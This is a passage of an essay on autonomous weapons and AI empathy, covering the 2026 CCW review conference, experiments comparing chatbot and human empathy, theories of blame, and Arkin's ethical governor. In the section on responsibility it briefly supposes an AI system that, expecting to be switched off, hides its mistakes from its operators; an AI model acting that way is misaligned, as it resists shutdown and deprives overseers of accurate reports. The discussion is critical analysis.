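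Austria, which wants a treaty, also argued in September that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. It said another round of discussion would not settle the outstanding issues. Austria and six other states, including Brazil and Mexico, proposed that the November conference start formal negotiations on a binding instrument.

Support for this had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, of which 70 were parties to the convention. In October 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiating an instrument.

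### The Review Conference

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of Saturday 21 November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection could have blocked the plan.

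They agreed instead that the experts would spend two years developing an instrument and would recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. This goes further than the previous mandate, which only required the group to formulate elements of an instrument. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026, and the ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

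The campaigners' complaint about delay is fair, since both armies in Ukraine are already testing these weapons. But a treaty that Russia and the United States refused to join would have bound neither of them in July. The majority could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as other states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties made those weapons harder to defend in public, but Russia joined neither and has used cluster munitions in Ukraine.

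The two years could still be useful if they settle how much a person must know and be able to do when she launches a weapon she cannot call back. Russia said in September that each state should decide this for itself, and it can block any other answer in 2028.

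## Whether a chatbot can have empathy, and what the experiments show

An operator watching live video of the wall in Zaporizhzhia might have turned the drone away because he felt for the people beside it. We don't expect that of software that looks for propane tanks. But chatbots now write messages that many people find more sympathetic than those from doctors, and psychologists have tested this in some detail. The results matter for responsibility because some philosophers think only a being capable of empathy can be held accountable for harm.

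### Recognising, sharing and caring

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, distinguish perspective taking, experience sharing and empathic concern. Suppose a woman whose father has died tells a friend that she had kept putting off a visit to him. The friend is taking her perspective if he recognises that she feels guilty as well as sad. He is sharing her experience if his own mood sinks as she talks. He feels empathic concern if he cares about her, and he may show it by bringing food the next day. People often have one of these without the others. A con artist may know exactly what a lonely widow feels and not care about her at all, while a good nurse can care about a frightened patient without being frightened.

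Recognizing feelings is the easiest part of empathy to test in a machine. Researchers can ask people to record what they feel, have the machine estimate those feelings from what they say, and compare the two.

Whether a chatbot shares a person's feelings is much harder to test. A language model has learned from so much human writing about feelings that it could produce "I feel your pain" whether or not it felt anything. Better evidence would be an internal state that is triggered by a person's distress and then affects the system's other behavior, as grief affects a person's sleep and work. Even then, philosophers would disagree about whether the system felt anything.

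People show they care mainly through what they do, especially when it is inconvenient. A friend who cares asks again next week and sometimes says unwelcome things. A chatbot could also ask again next week, but a calendar reminder could do the same, so asking again does not by itself show caring. Wenger and colleagues hold that AI has no emotional experience and no genuine motive to relieve suffering, so its expressions of empathy are fake. They assume this view in their experiments and do not test it.

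### Doctors, crisis workers and ChatGPT

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to the subject. It used 195 random questions from a Reddit forum where volunteer doctors answer the public. In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers gave it the same questions. Three health professionals then compared the doctor's and ChatGPT's answers to each question without being told which was which.

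| | Doctors | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 52 words | 211 words |
| Good or very good quality | 22.1% | 78.5% |
| Empathetic or very empathetic | 4.6% | 45.1% |

The raters preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 comparisons. In one case, somebody had run into a metal bar and asked whether to see a doctor. The doctor replied with a list of warning signs. The raters scored this reply slightly higher for quality than ChatGPT's (4.67 against 4.33 out of 5) but much lower for empathy (2.33 against 4.67), and all three raters preferred ChatGPT's answer.

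The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage, because they were answering strangers without pay and wrote short replies. The raters' initials also match those of five of the paper's authors. Hiding the source of each answer may not have worked, because chatbots have a recognisable style. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of advice about medicines, three evaluators each read 70 chatbot answers and, between them, failed only once to recognise an answer as a chatbot's.

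*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with a large online sample and got the same result. It also counted what the answers contained, and the chatbot's had more validation of the patient's feelings, more praise for seeking help and more encouragement to follow up. They also seemed less hurried. A doctor with enough time could write all of this, so these studies partly measure how busy doctors are.

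Newer models do well on the same kind of test. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors gave doctors' Reddit replies more negative ratings for empathy than replies from GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also rated GPT-5's replies as not empathetic more often than Gemini's. How sympathetic a chatbot sounds therefore seems to depend partly on how the company built it.

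*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared GPT-4 with more skilled human responders. In four experiments, 556 people read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by GPT-4 and one by a person. In the first two, the human replies came from people the researchers had picked as the most compassionate of a group of ten. In the other two, they came from volunteers on a Toronto crisis line.

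| Experiment 3: GPT-4 against crisis workers | Readers did not know the source | Readers knew the source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's lead in compassion (five-point scale) | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| How often readers preferred GPT-4's reply | 74% | 62% |

The machine's lead shrank when readers knew who had written what, but it did not disappear. The lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

Crisis workers normally help by telephone, where they can listen and ask questions, but here they had to write one reply to a short account that the researchers had made up. They did no better than the selected amateurs, so the test probably measured how well people write kind replies. The fourth experiment also rated how "responsive" each reply was, on a scale that gave credit for agreeing with the person. Agreeing is often kind, but a caring friend may have to tell someone he is wrong.

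### The same words under another label

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people about their own lives, because readers of somebody else's story are not the ones who need comfort. According to a Korean course page that reruns the analysis on the team's published data, 501 people described a complicated situation they were in and rated how strongly they felt six emotions, such as fear and anger. Either Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, or another participant then wrote each person a reply. The researchers told some recipients that their reply came from Bing Chat and others that it came from a person, and this was sometimes untrue. The 456 people who finished rated how heard the reply made them feel, on a scale from 1 to 7.

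| | From AI | From a person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who really wrote the reply | 5.74 | 5.17 | AI ahead by 0.57 |
| Who the recipient thought wrote it | 5.13 | 5.81 | Person ahead by 0.68 |

The two effects were independent, so they can be added. An honestly labelled chatbot reply gains 0.57 from being written by a chatbot and loses 0.68 from the label, so it rates about the same as an honestly labelled reply from a person. The label mattered even more when people rated how connected they felt to whoever had replied. USC (2024), the team's university, reports that some recipients felt uneasy on learning that a sympathetic message came from a machine, and that people who liked AI marked such messages down less.

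Yin and colleagues also found that the AI was better than the human responders at detecting what the recipients felt. This is evidence that the AI recognized emotions, because the recipients had recorded theirs beforehand. But the human responders were untrained strangers working from the same description. A sister who knows that a recipient always jokes when he is frightened might do much better.

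Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that people rated the same AI-generated messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, some participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately. Participants also felt much less positive about a reply labelled as human if they suspected AI had helped to write it.

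That suspicion matters to any doctor who lets software draft her messages to patients. In the first experiment of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, from AI, or from both together. They rated advice labelled as coming from both as less empathic than advice labelled as human, and no more empathic than advice labelled as AI. A doctor who admits to using the software may therefore seem less caring to her patients, which gives her a reason not to tell them.

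Whether a partner is labelled as human or AI can also affect how close people feel to it. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, ran two randomised studies in which 492 people had online text conversations based on a procedure for helping strangers become friends. In emotionally engaging conversations, participants felt closer to an AI partner than to a human one, but only if they believed the AI was human. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) point out that people think of AI as unable to feel, care or invest in a relationship, and that these qualities make support effective.

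### Choosing a person anyway

Outside a laboratory, people usually choose whom to confide in, and Wenger and colleagues gave participants that choice, with honest labels. In the first three studies, participants imagined a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep, and then picked a reply from a "human" deck or an "AI" deck. In the fourth, they described six real events from their lives and later received replies from the sources they had chosen. ChatGPT wrote the AI replies in at least three of the four studies.

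| Study | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults | Student assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | Student assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 students | Selected writers and crisis workers | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 148 adults | Strangers recruited online | 58.4% | 0.26 |

People chose the human more often but rated the AI's replies higher. The ratings in the first study combine several questions, while those in the others measure how heard people felt. The AI's lead was much smaller in the third study, where the human writers were better. Participants did not get both replies to the same situation, so some of the lead may also come from which situations they brought to the AI and which to a human. Someone might ask the AI about a bad day at work but a person about a divorce,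 which is harder to respond to well.

All these experiments were short. Wenger and colleagues say their results don't show how the value of AI empathy changes with repeated use, or how it compares with empathy from a friend. They think the reluctance to choose AI may fade with good experiences. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also want longer studies. They warn that people who get used to unconditional support from a machine may come to expect it from other people, or may hear too little disagreement when they are harming themselves, and a single reply cannot reveal either problem. A useful study would follow chatbot users for months and record whether they talked to their friends more or less.

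Apart from the test of emotion recognition, none of these results is evidence that a machine has empathy, since people can find a greetings card compassionate. The ratings are not good evidence of the human writers' empathy either. In Wenger's first two studies, five student assistants each wrote 40 replies to people who did not exist, so they had nobody to care about. The ratings measure how a message reads and what the reader believes about its source, and Rubin's experiments show that this belief can change while the words stay the same.

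### Does empathy need feeling, or cost?

Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argue that AI faces obstacles in principle to replacing human empathy in health care, which better engineering will not remove. In their view, empathy includes an emotional response to the patient. Halpern, a psychiatrist, has long held that a doctor's own feelings guide what she notices. For example, a doctor who becomes uneasy while a patient describes his fall may ask who else was in the house. A system without feelings would have to find some other way to notice what matters.

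A supporter of AI can reply that this treats feeling as a means to an end, so the patient is no worse off if software learns from thousands of consultations to ask the same question at the same moment. That is right about the question, but the patient may also want his injuries to matter to the doctor.

Anat Perry, a psychologist who worked with Rubin on the nine studies, emphasizes the effort that human empathy takes. People have limited time and energy, so when someone spends some of it on you, you learn that you are important to them. A chatbot can attend to a million people at once, so its attention doesn't show any of them that they matter more than anyone else. People's willingness to wait weeks for a human reply fits this argument well.

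Wenger's results offer less support for Perry's argument. Participants gave higher ratings to replies that seemed to have taken effort, as Perry would expect, but they thought the AI's replies had taken more effort than the human ones. They may have answered as if the AI were a person, or assumed that a long and careful message took work to write. If Perry is right about why effort matters, the apparent effort in the AI's replies didn't mean what participants took it to mean, as when a person treasures a handwritten letter without knowing that a machine wrote it.

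Functionalists think that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, so what a machine is made of does not rule out its having empathy. A calculator really adds, although it has no brain. Critics answer that simulating something need not produce it, since a computer simulation of a storm makes nobody wet. They disagree about whether empathy is more like adding or more like rain. Recognising feelings looks like adding, since a system that reliably works out what people feel has recognised it. Sharing feelings and caring about people are more doubtful, but a functionalist can say that these are also roles, only more demanding ones.

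Functionalism does not imply that today's chatbots care about anyone. A person's concern lasts after the conversation and competes with other things she wants to do, for example by making her late for work. The sympathy in a chatbot's reply seems to affect little beyond the next few sentences, though a company could build a system in which it had more lasting effects.

Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron and two colleagues defended empathic AI in 2024. Wenger and colleagues, who include Inzlicht and Cameron, describe the approach as looking at empathy from the recipient's side. On this view, what matters is whether the recipient feels comforted and understood. Someone with nobody to call at night may not care what is going on inside the program. Machines also do not tire of people's troubles, are available wherever there is a connection, and are consistent in quality.

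This is a good argument for letting him use it. But it covers only part of what people get from empathy, because someone who cares about you may also do something for you. A more sympathetic chatbot would not have got Jake Moffatt a refund from Air Canada, and a warm message about his dead grandmother might have made the wrong rule it gave him easier to believe.

### Could a machine itself be responsible?

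Suppose a clinic's chatbot wrongly tells a man to stop taking his blood thinner, and he has a stroke. His daughter sends the chatbot an angry message, and it replies with a long, moving apology. Has anything taken responsibility?

Gogoshin groups the philosopher David Shoemaker with those who think of blame as communication. On this view, to blame someone is to demand proper regard and expect a response. Miranda Fricker, who shares the view, thinks blame aims at remorse. Shoemaker infers that we can hold someone accountable only if he can grasp the demand, which means seeing what happened from the victim's side and being moved by it. The chatbot's apology has the right words, but if the father's stroke did not matter to the chatbot, then on Shoemaker's theory it has not grasped the daughter's demand.

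Psychopaths are the test case for this theory. Many can tell what other people feel, and some use that knowledge to manipulate their victims, but the victims' suffering does not move them. Shoemaker thinks we can call a psychopath cruel but cannot fairly hold him accountable in this sense. A chatbot that recognises feelings without sharing them or caring about them is similar, except that it may have no character to call cruel.

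One objection is that psychopaths may be able to empathise. The neuroscientists Christian Keysers and Valeria Gazzola distinguish the ability to empathise from the tendency to do so, and think psychopaths may mainly lack the tendency. If a psychopath could be moved by his victims but seldom is, he would be accountable under Shoemaker's own theory. The same argument would not make a chatbot accountable, since nobody has shown that it has the ability.

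Other philosophers reject the theory itself. Matthew Talbert and Angela Smith treat blame as a protest. When a psychopath robs someone, he acts as if her interests counted for nothing, and she can object to that even if he will never understand. According to Gogoshin, such a protest can seek acknowledgement from the wider moral community as well as from the wrongdoer. On this view a machine could deserve blame without having empathy, but only if its conduct expressed an attitude to the victim. A chatbot's wrong advice about a blood thinner probably expresses none. Sparrow's bomber is a better candidate for blame, because it kills prisoners to save itself trouble, though Sparrow would say that we cannot punish it. The daughter may have more reason to protest against the clinic, if it gave patients the chatbot without testing it.

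Dennett's defence of blame as a deterrent sets a much lower bar, since it covers anyone rational enough to be put off by the consequences. Current chatbots do not follow news about lawsuits and become more careful. Engineers can change them by further training, but then the threat of a lawsuit has deterred the engineers' employer. A future system that changed its plans because it expected its operators to switch it off might meet Dennett's standard, but it would also have a reason to hide its mistakes from them, as people do. R. Jay Wallace objects that theories of this kind reduce blame to rewards and punishments. His objection seems especially fair here, since few people would call a system responsible merely because it avoids being switched off.

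Victoria McGeer and Manuel Vargas think that blame not only deters people but also teaches them to notice moral reasons. McGeer argues that we develop and keep this ability only through other people's reactions. Parents blame a child partly so that she will become responsible enough to deserve it. A machine might therefore become responsible by degrees if it learned from blame in this way. The clinic's chatbot may stop giving the daughter the mistaken advice for the rest of the conversation, but it could give the next patient the same advice unless somebody at the clinic reads her angry complaint, learns from it and has the software changed.

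Gogoshin assumes without much argument that AI cannot deserve blame simply for what it has done, and that it cannot have the good or ill will that matters in many theories of responsibility. If Gogoshin means present machines, this is compatible with List's suggestion that an AI system might one day be responsible. But a fluent apology is no evidence that a chatbot is responsible now. Elinor Mason holds that people can take responsibility for some things they did not fully control, as long as the actions were really theirs, and that this is valuable because it repairs relationships. The chatbot and the daughter have no relationship to repair, and the chatbot could generate the same apology for a mistake it had not made.

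Suppose engineers did build a machine that met Shoemaker's condition, so that it understood what the stroke meant to the family and was moved by it. It would have no money to compensate them, and it might have no power to change its own training or leave the clinic. The managers would still have chosen to let it advise patients, and its responsibility would add to theirs, just as List and Pettit think a company's responsibility adds to its members'. Because the machine could also suffer from being blamed, the clinic would have a duty not to use it as a new kind of moral crumple zone.

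## The soldier who holds fire: empathy as an argument about autonomous weapons

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell decided not to shoot an enemy soldier, partly because the man was holding up his trousers. *Looking back on the Spanish war* (Orwell, 1943) describes how he and another man went out before dawn to snipe at a Fascist trench near Huesca and were still in a ditch at daylight, with two hundred yards of open ground behind them. When aircraft from their own side came over, a man jumped out of the enemy trench and ran along the top of it half-dressed. Orwell had come to shoot Fascists, but this man was "visibly a fellow-creature, similar to yourself".

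He also had less noble reasons. He was a poor shot, and he wanted to get back while the enemy was looking at the sky. He thought the incident proved very little, because such things happen in every war.

Michael Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, an influential book on the ethics of war, compares Orwell's story with four others.

| Who had the chance to shoot | What the enemy soldier was doing | What happened |
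|---|---|---|
| Wilfred Owen's company, 1917 | Running towards them with his head down, looking funny | Nobody fired, and they soon captured him |
| Robert Graves, First World War | Taking a bath | Graves handed the rifle to a sergeant, who shot the man |
| Orwell, Spanish Civil War | Running with his trousers in his hands | Orwell did not fire |
| Raleigh Trevelyan, Second World War | Wandering about at sunrise | Trevelyan told his man to scare him away |
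| Emilio Lussu, First World War | Lighting a cigarette | Lussu and his corporal both refused to fire |

Killing any of these men would have been lawful. Walzer thinks a soldier remains open to attack even in his bath, because he belongs to a class of people trained and armed to fight. Walzer calls the refusals acts of kindness, in which soldiers were "doing less than is permitted". An autonomous weapon in Orwell's ditch would presumably have fired if it could recognise an enemy soldier and had been ordered to attack one.

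### The argument from mercy

Opponents of autonomous weapons can turn these stories into an argument:

1. Soldiers sometimes spare an enemy whom they could lawfully kill, because they see him as a fellow human being.
2. It is good that they do, although he has no right to it.
3. An autonomous weapon cannot spare anyone for this reason.
4. Therefore an army that replaces soldiers with such weapons loses something good.

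This argument does not depend on a responsibility gap, since it would apply even if a general accepted responsibility for every death. But it gives only one reason against the weapons, and an army might gain something more important by using them.

Nobody knows how often soldiers show mercy. Walzer doubts that Orwell had much evidence for saying it happens all the time. The American army historian S. L. A. Marshall reported that only about 15% of the men he interviewed had fired at the enemy in an engagement, although 80% had the chance to. Historians have since questioned his figures, and fear or confusion can keep a man from firing as easily as kindness can.

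The third premise is also open to doubt, because a programmer could write restraint into the software. In the American Civil War, Francis Lieber's code for the Union Army forbade soldiers to fire on sentries except to drive them back. A machine could obey such a rule more reliably than a frightened recruit. But it is hard to list in advance everything that might move a soldier to mercy, and few lawyers would have thought to include the sight of an enemy smoking a cigarette. An enemy who learned that robots spared men with their trousers down would also start sending messengers out that way. Walzer adds that agreements to fight only in set battles have never lasted, because they favour the larger and better-equipped army.

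Even a machine with good rules would remove the chance that the person holding the gun will be kinder than his orders, because an army can program only the mercy it wants to show. Lussu held fire although he knew it was his duty to shoot. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) made a political version of this point. A dictator has to worry that his troops will refuse to shoot at a crowd, but robots would not refuse. This argument is stronger than Orwell's story because the people at risk are civilians, and because a ruler who fears a refusal may never give the order.

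### Dignity and the right reasons

In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, asked governments to suspend work on lethal robots until they had agreed on rules. He thought a human should make the decision to kill and bear the moral weight of each death, and that handing the decision to a machine removes a chance for someone to deliberate.

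Human Rights Watch took up the argument in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), saying that autonomous weapons would reduce people to data and could not understand the value of a life. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in Ethics & International Affairs, political theorist Elke Schwarz similarly describes responsibility as a relation between people, in which the people an attack affects count as humans and not as datapoints.

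The argument from dignity says that killing a person respects his dignity only if whoever decides to kill him understands what is at stake. No machine understands this, so an autonomous weapon wrongs even a soldier whom it may lawfully kill. A speaker at a panel reported in *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) called this worry "the missing human" and distinguished it from the worry that machines know too little to be accurate. Better software might make the weapons more accurate, but a human still wouldn't be making the decision.

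A human being may be present and still show no respect. A sniper who enjoys killing does not honour his victim by understanding that the victim wants to live. Human decisions only make respect possible, so the argument supports preserving that possibility better than it supports the claim that every death at human hands is more dignified.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser start from that sniper in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They imagine a racist who joins an army because a just war lets him kill people he hates. He obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets, yet it seems wrong to send him if a decent soldier could go instead. They conclude that it matters whether the one who kills acts for the right reasons, which a machine cannot do even if it always picks the right target.

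A racist soldier is an imperfect comparison for an autonomous weapon, because he acts for bad reasons and the machine acts for none. The machine is more like a soldier who feels nothing and follows the rules, and people are less sure that sending him is wrong. The argument also seems limited, because if the racist would kill ten fewer civilians than his decent but clumsy comrade, the families of those ten would have good reason to prefer the racist. Acting for the right reasons may decide the choice between weapons that do equally little harm, but it is a poor reason to accept many more deaths.

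### Soldiers' other emotions

Fear and anger also affect what soldiers do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers because they need not have these emotions. He relies heavily on a 2006 survey by the US Army's Surgeon General of soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq.

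| Finding | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite training | 28% | 31% |

About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, and 17% thought that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating people as those with low levels. Losing a team member was also associated with more violations.

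These figures are good evidence that anger is dangerous, but they do not measure atrocities. Arkin defines an atrocity as the killing of a noncombatant, while the 10% had hit or kicked someone or damaged property without need. Arkin's account of the survey also gives no figure for how often soldiers held back. *Ethical Robots on the Battlefield?*, a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, criticises the frequent use of this survey in the debate and argues that people have underestimated human conduct in war.

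Arkin's other reasons do not depend on the survey. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait when a target is uncertain. It would not share the human habit of ignoring evidence that conflicts with expectations, which may have contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working beside soldiers could also report their crimes, which many of the people surveyed were unwilling to do. This last advantage is real, but it does not require the robot to be armed.

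Some of the causes of war crimes that Arkin lists, such as unclear orders and pressure for a high body count, come from commanders. Replacing an angry private with a machine would leave those causes in place.

Holding fire out of doubt is also different from mercy. Orwell knew that the man was an enemy soldier. Arkin measures success by harm to noncombatants and their property, so whether Orwell's man lives doesn't affect the result. To illustrate with numbers how much this choice of measure matters, suppose that human soldiers and two kinds of robot fight the same battles.

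| Who fights | Civilians killed | Enemy soldiers spared out of mercy |
|---|---|---|
| Human soldiers | 30 | 10 |
| A much better robot | 12 | 0 |
| A slightly better robot | 25 | 0 |

Arkin would prefer either robot to human soldiers. Somebody who counts every life equally would prefer the first robot, which saves 18 civilians and kills 10 more soldiers, but not the second, which saves only 5. The laws of war give more protection to civilians, which supports Arkin's view, and a spared soldier may kill somebody the next day. But if the spared soldier's life counts for something, a robot has to be more than slightly better than a human being to make up for its lack of mercy.

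### How the ethical governor would work

Arkin and his colleagues built a prototype of what they call an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. They tested it on a simulated aircraft. It works as a last check between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon:

1. The control software proposes an attack.
2. A second program turns sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
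3. The governor confirms that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, then checks the statements against the prohibitions in the laws of war and the mission's orders. A single breach stops the attack.
4. The governor looks for an order that requires the attack. If it finds none, the robot does not fire.
5. It searches for the weapon and aiming point that would do the least harm to civilians and buildings, and compares this harm with the importance of the target on a scale from 1 to 5. Too much harm stops the attack.
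6. If it stops the attack, it reports the reason.

In one simulation, the aircraft found enemy soldiers attending a funeral. The governor stopped the attack because cemeteries were on its list of protected cultural sites. A human pilot might also have held fire, but perhaps because he had buried a friend himself. He would have had the same reason to spare the mourners if they had gathered in an open field, where no rule would have led the governor to stop the attack.

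In another simulation, a convoy stood near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a place to drop a bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. A conscientious officer applies the law in roughly this way, and an officer under fire might apply it less well.

The soldier Orwell chose not to shoot would count as a lawful target under the first three steps, since he was neither surrendering nor wounded. The fourth step would save him if nobody had ordered attacks on soldiers like him. Sparing him goes beyond what the law requires, but the restraint would come from whoever wrote the orders.

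The design assumes that the robot can tell soldiers from civilians, which Arkin's team expected to become possible. The governor would also repeat errors in its data. Given the entry that listed the Minab school as part of a naval base, it would not have identified the school as protected. Two people must give special permission to change the stored laws of war, which guards against a rogue operator but not against a government that controls both people.

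Arkin did not know whether the Pentagon would use the design. He told the journalist Paul Hyman that researchers hand in a project and get little or no feedback.

### Simulated guilt

The governor acts before an attack. *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) describes a function, called guilt, that acts afterwards. According to Barker's *Robotic Guilt*, a short post relaying a New York Times report, the program compares the expected destruction from a weapon with the actual destruction. If the difference is too large, the guilt level passes a threshold and the robot stops using the weapon. In Arkin's design, criticism from a human can also raise the level.

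Suppose, for illustration, that the robot's guilt is a running total of the houses destroyed beyond the number expected, and that the robot stops using its missiles when the total passes five.

| Strike | Houses it expected to destroy | Houses it destroyed | Guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 6: stops using missiles |

The third strike destroys the most houses but adds no guilt, because it went as planned. A person who feels guilty may be troubled by that kind of strike. The function responds to errors in prediction, which makes it a useful safety device, since a commander would want to know that a missile keeps doing more damage than its makers promised.

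The robot's simulated guilt changes its behavior, as guilt does in people. But psychologists divide empathy into estimating what someone feels, sharing that feeling and caring about the person, and the simulated guilt does none of these for the victim. It would also come too late to help the man Orwell chose not to shoot, and it would have stayed at zero if the robot had killed him cleanly with one bullet.

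Arkin and Ulam think their method could extend to compassion and empathy. A designer might build software that recognised helpless enemies and held fire when killing them would achieve little. A functionalist could call this a simple kind of mercy, since the enemy would survive just as he would if a soldier had spared him. But an army would still have to choose to install the software, and armies have less reason to want it than software that avoids wasting missiles.

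### Drones and cruise missiles

Armies already kill people with weapons that show no mercy. Anyone who objects to autonomous weapons on this ground has to explain why the objection does not apply equally to a cruise missile, or to a drone whose pilot is thousands of miles away.

| | Remotely piloted drone | Cruise missile | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercy: can somebody see the person and hold back? | Yes, while the pilot is watching | Usually not after launch | Not after launch, unless somebody can call it off |
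| Dignity: did a human decide on this death? | Yes, often on this particular person | On the place, but perhaps not on the people there | On an area and a kind of target |
| Right reasons: whose reasons count? | The pilot's and the commander's | The commander's | The commander's, unless the choice is really the machine's |

A drone's pilot can show mercy. He may watch a man for hours and see him play with his children. But distance may also make killing easier. Arkin quotes writers who think people who kill from far away can pretend their targets are not human, and he notes that operators have misused drones under their direct control. The three arguments give little reason to ban piloted drones, but they do give reasons to worry about how pilots work.

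The cruise missile is a harder case for opponents of autonomous weapons. Whoever launched the missiles at Minab could not have been moved by the sight of a pupil if they never saw one, so the argument from mercy counts against cruise missiles as well as autonomous weapons. Its defenders can accept this and reply that long-range weapons have already made war less merciful, which is no reason to give up the mercy that remains. This is a reasonable answer, but it means the strength of the argument depends on what a new weapon replaces. An autonomous missile that replaces a cruise missile removes almost no chances for mercy, while a robot that replaces a sentry removes many.

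Under the argument from dignity, cruise missiles and autonomous weapons differ in degree. An officer who launches a cruise missile has at least decided to destroy a particular place, whereas the commander of an autonomous weapon may not know which place it will hit. But if dignity requires thinking about each individual, most artillery does not meet that requirement either.

The argument from right reasons distinguishes an autonomous weapon from a cruise missile only if the autonomous weapon makes its own decisions. A cruise missile makes none, so the reasons that matter are its commander's. If an autonomous weapon is also only a tool, its commander's reasons are again the ones that matter, and they can be good ones. The argument therefore depends on autonomy in the same strong sense as Sparrow's killer robot, and examples of that robot are hard to find because it requires such strong autonomy.

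### A few seconds to approve

Requiring a human to approve each attack may not bring back the chance of mercy. Trevelyan had to decide quickly and still spared the man at sunrise, but he was looking at him. An officer who sees an icon on a screen may have just as long to decide but see nothing that would move them to mercy.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted an unnamed intelligence officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked for attack in Gaza, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked targets independently. If the officer's account is right, he was in the loop, but his check was designed to catch only one kind of mistake, and a man holding up his trousers would still have been approved as a target.

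One of Arkin's arguments for autonomy is the speed of battle. In The World (2013), he wrote that battle often moves too fast for people to reach fully informed and rational decisions about lethal force. That may be true of a missile attack on a ship, but speed is a weaker reason for autonomy when the attackers chose the pace, as they did on the first day of the war against Iran.

A person can decide badly even with more time. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Modern War Institute at West Point, 2026), Ray Ramos describes a battle in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. His platoon of Rangers had been fighting for twenty hours. Radio intercepts showed that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, but they fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

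Ramos accepts that AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the evidence, but says that "AI computes; it does not judge." He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. He opposes them in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

His own story is awkward evidence for that conclusion, because he used his judgment and was wrong. Every report he had pointed the same way, and a supporter of Arkin could argue that a machine would have been less prone to confirmation bias. The story is better evidence about answerability. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his, although he may not have deserved much blame. He could also explain why his men fired where they did, which the officer who sent Sparrow's bomber could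 not.

Ramos thought he was firing at an enemy who was about to attack, so the story does not test mercy. Approval leaves room for mercy only if the person giving it sees a human being, has time to take in what he sees, and can refuse without risking his career. The weapon must also hold fire if he does nothing. A rule that required only a human's approval would not guarantee any of these conditions.

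### What churches and the Red Cross ask for

Religious bodies disagree about how much a human must do. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, his successor, Leo XIV, criticised political and military leaders for avoiding responsibility by delegating such decisions to machines. The public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, was more permissive. In a 2019 statement of principles, it said that AI might reduce the loss of life in war, and required human "oversight or review" of any lethal action. A review can take place after the target is dead, in which case someone would be answerable for the death but no one would have had the chance to show mercy.

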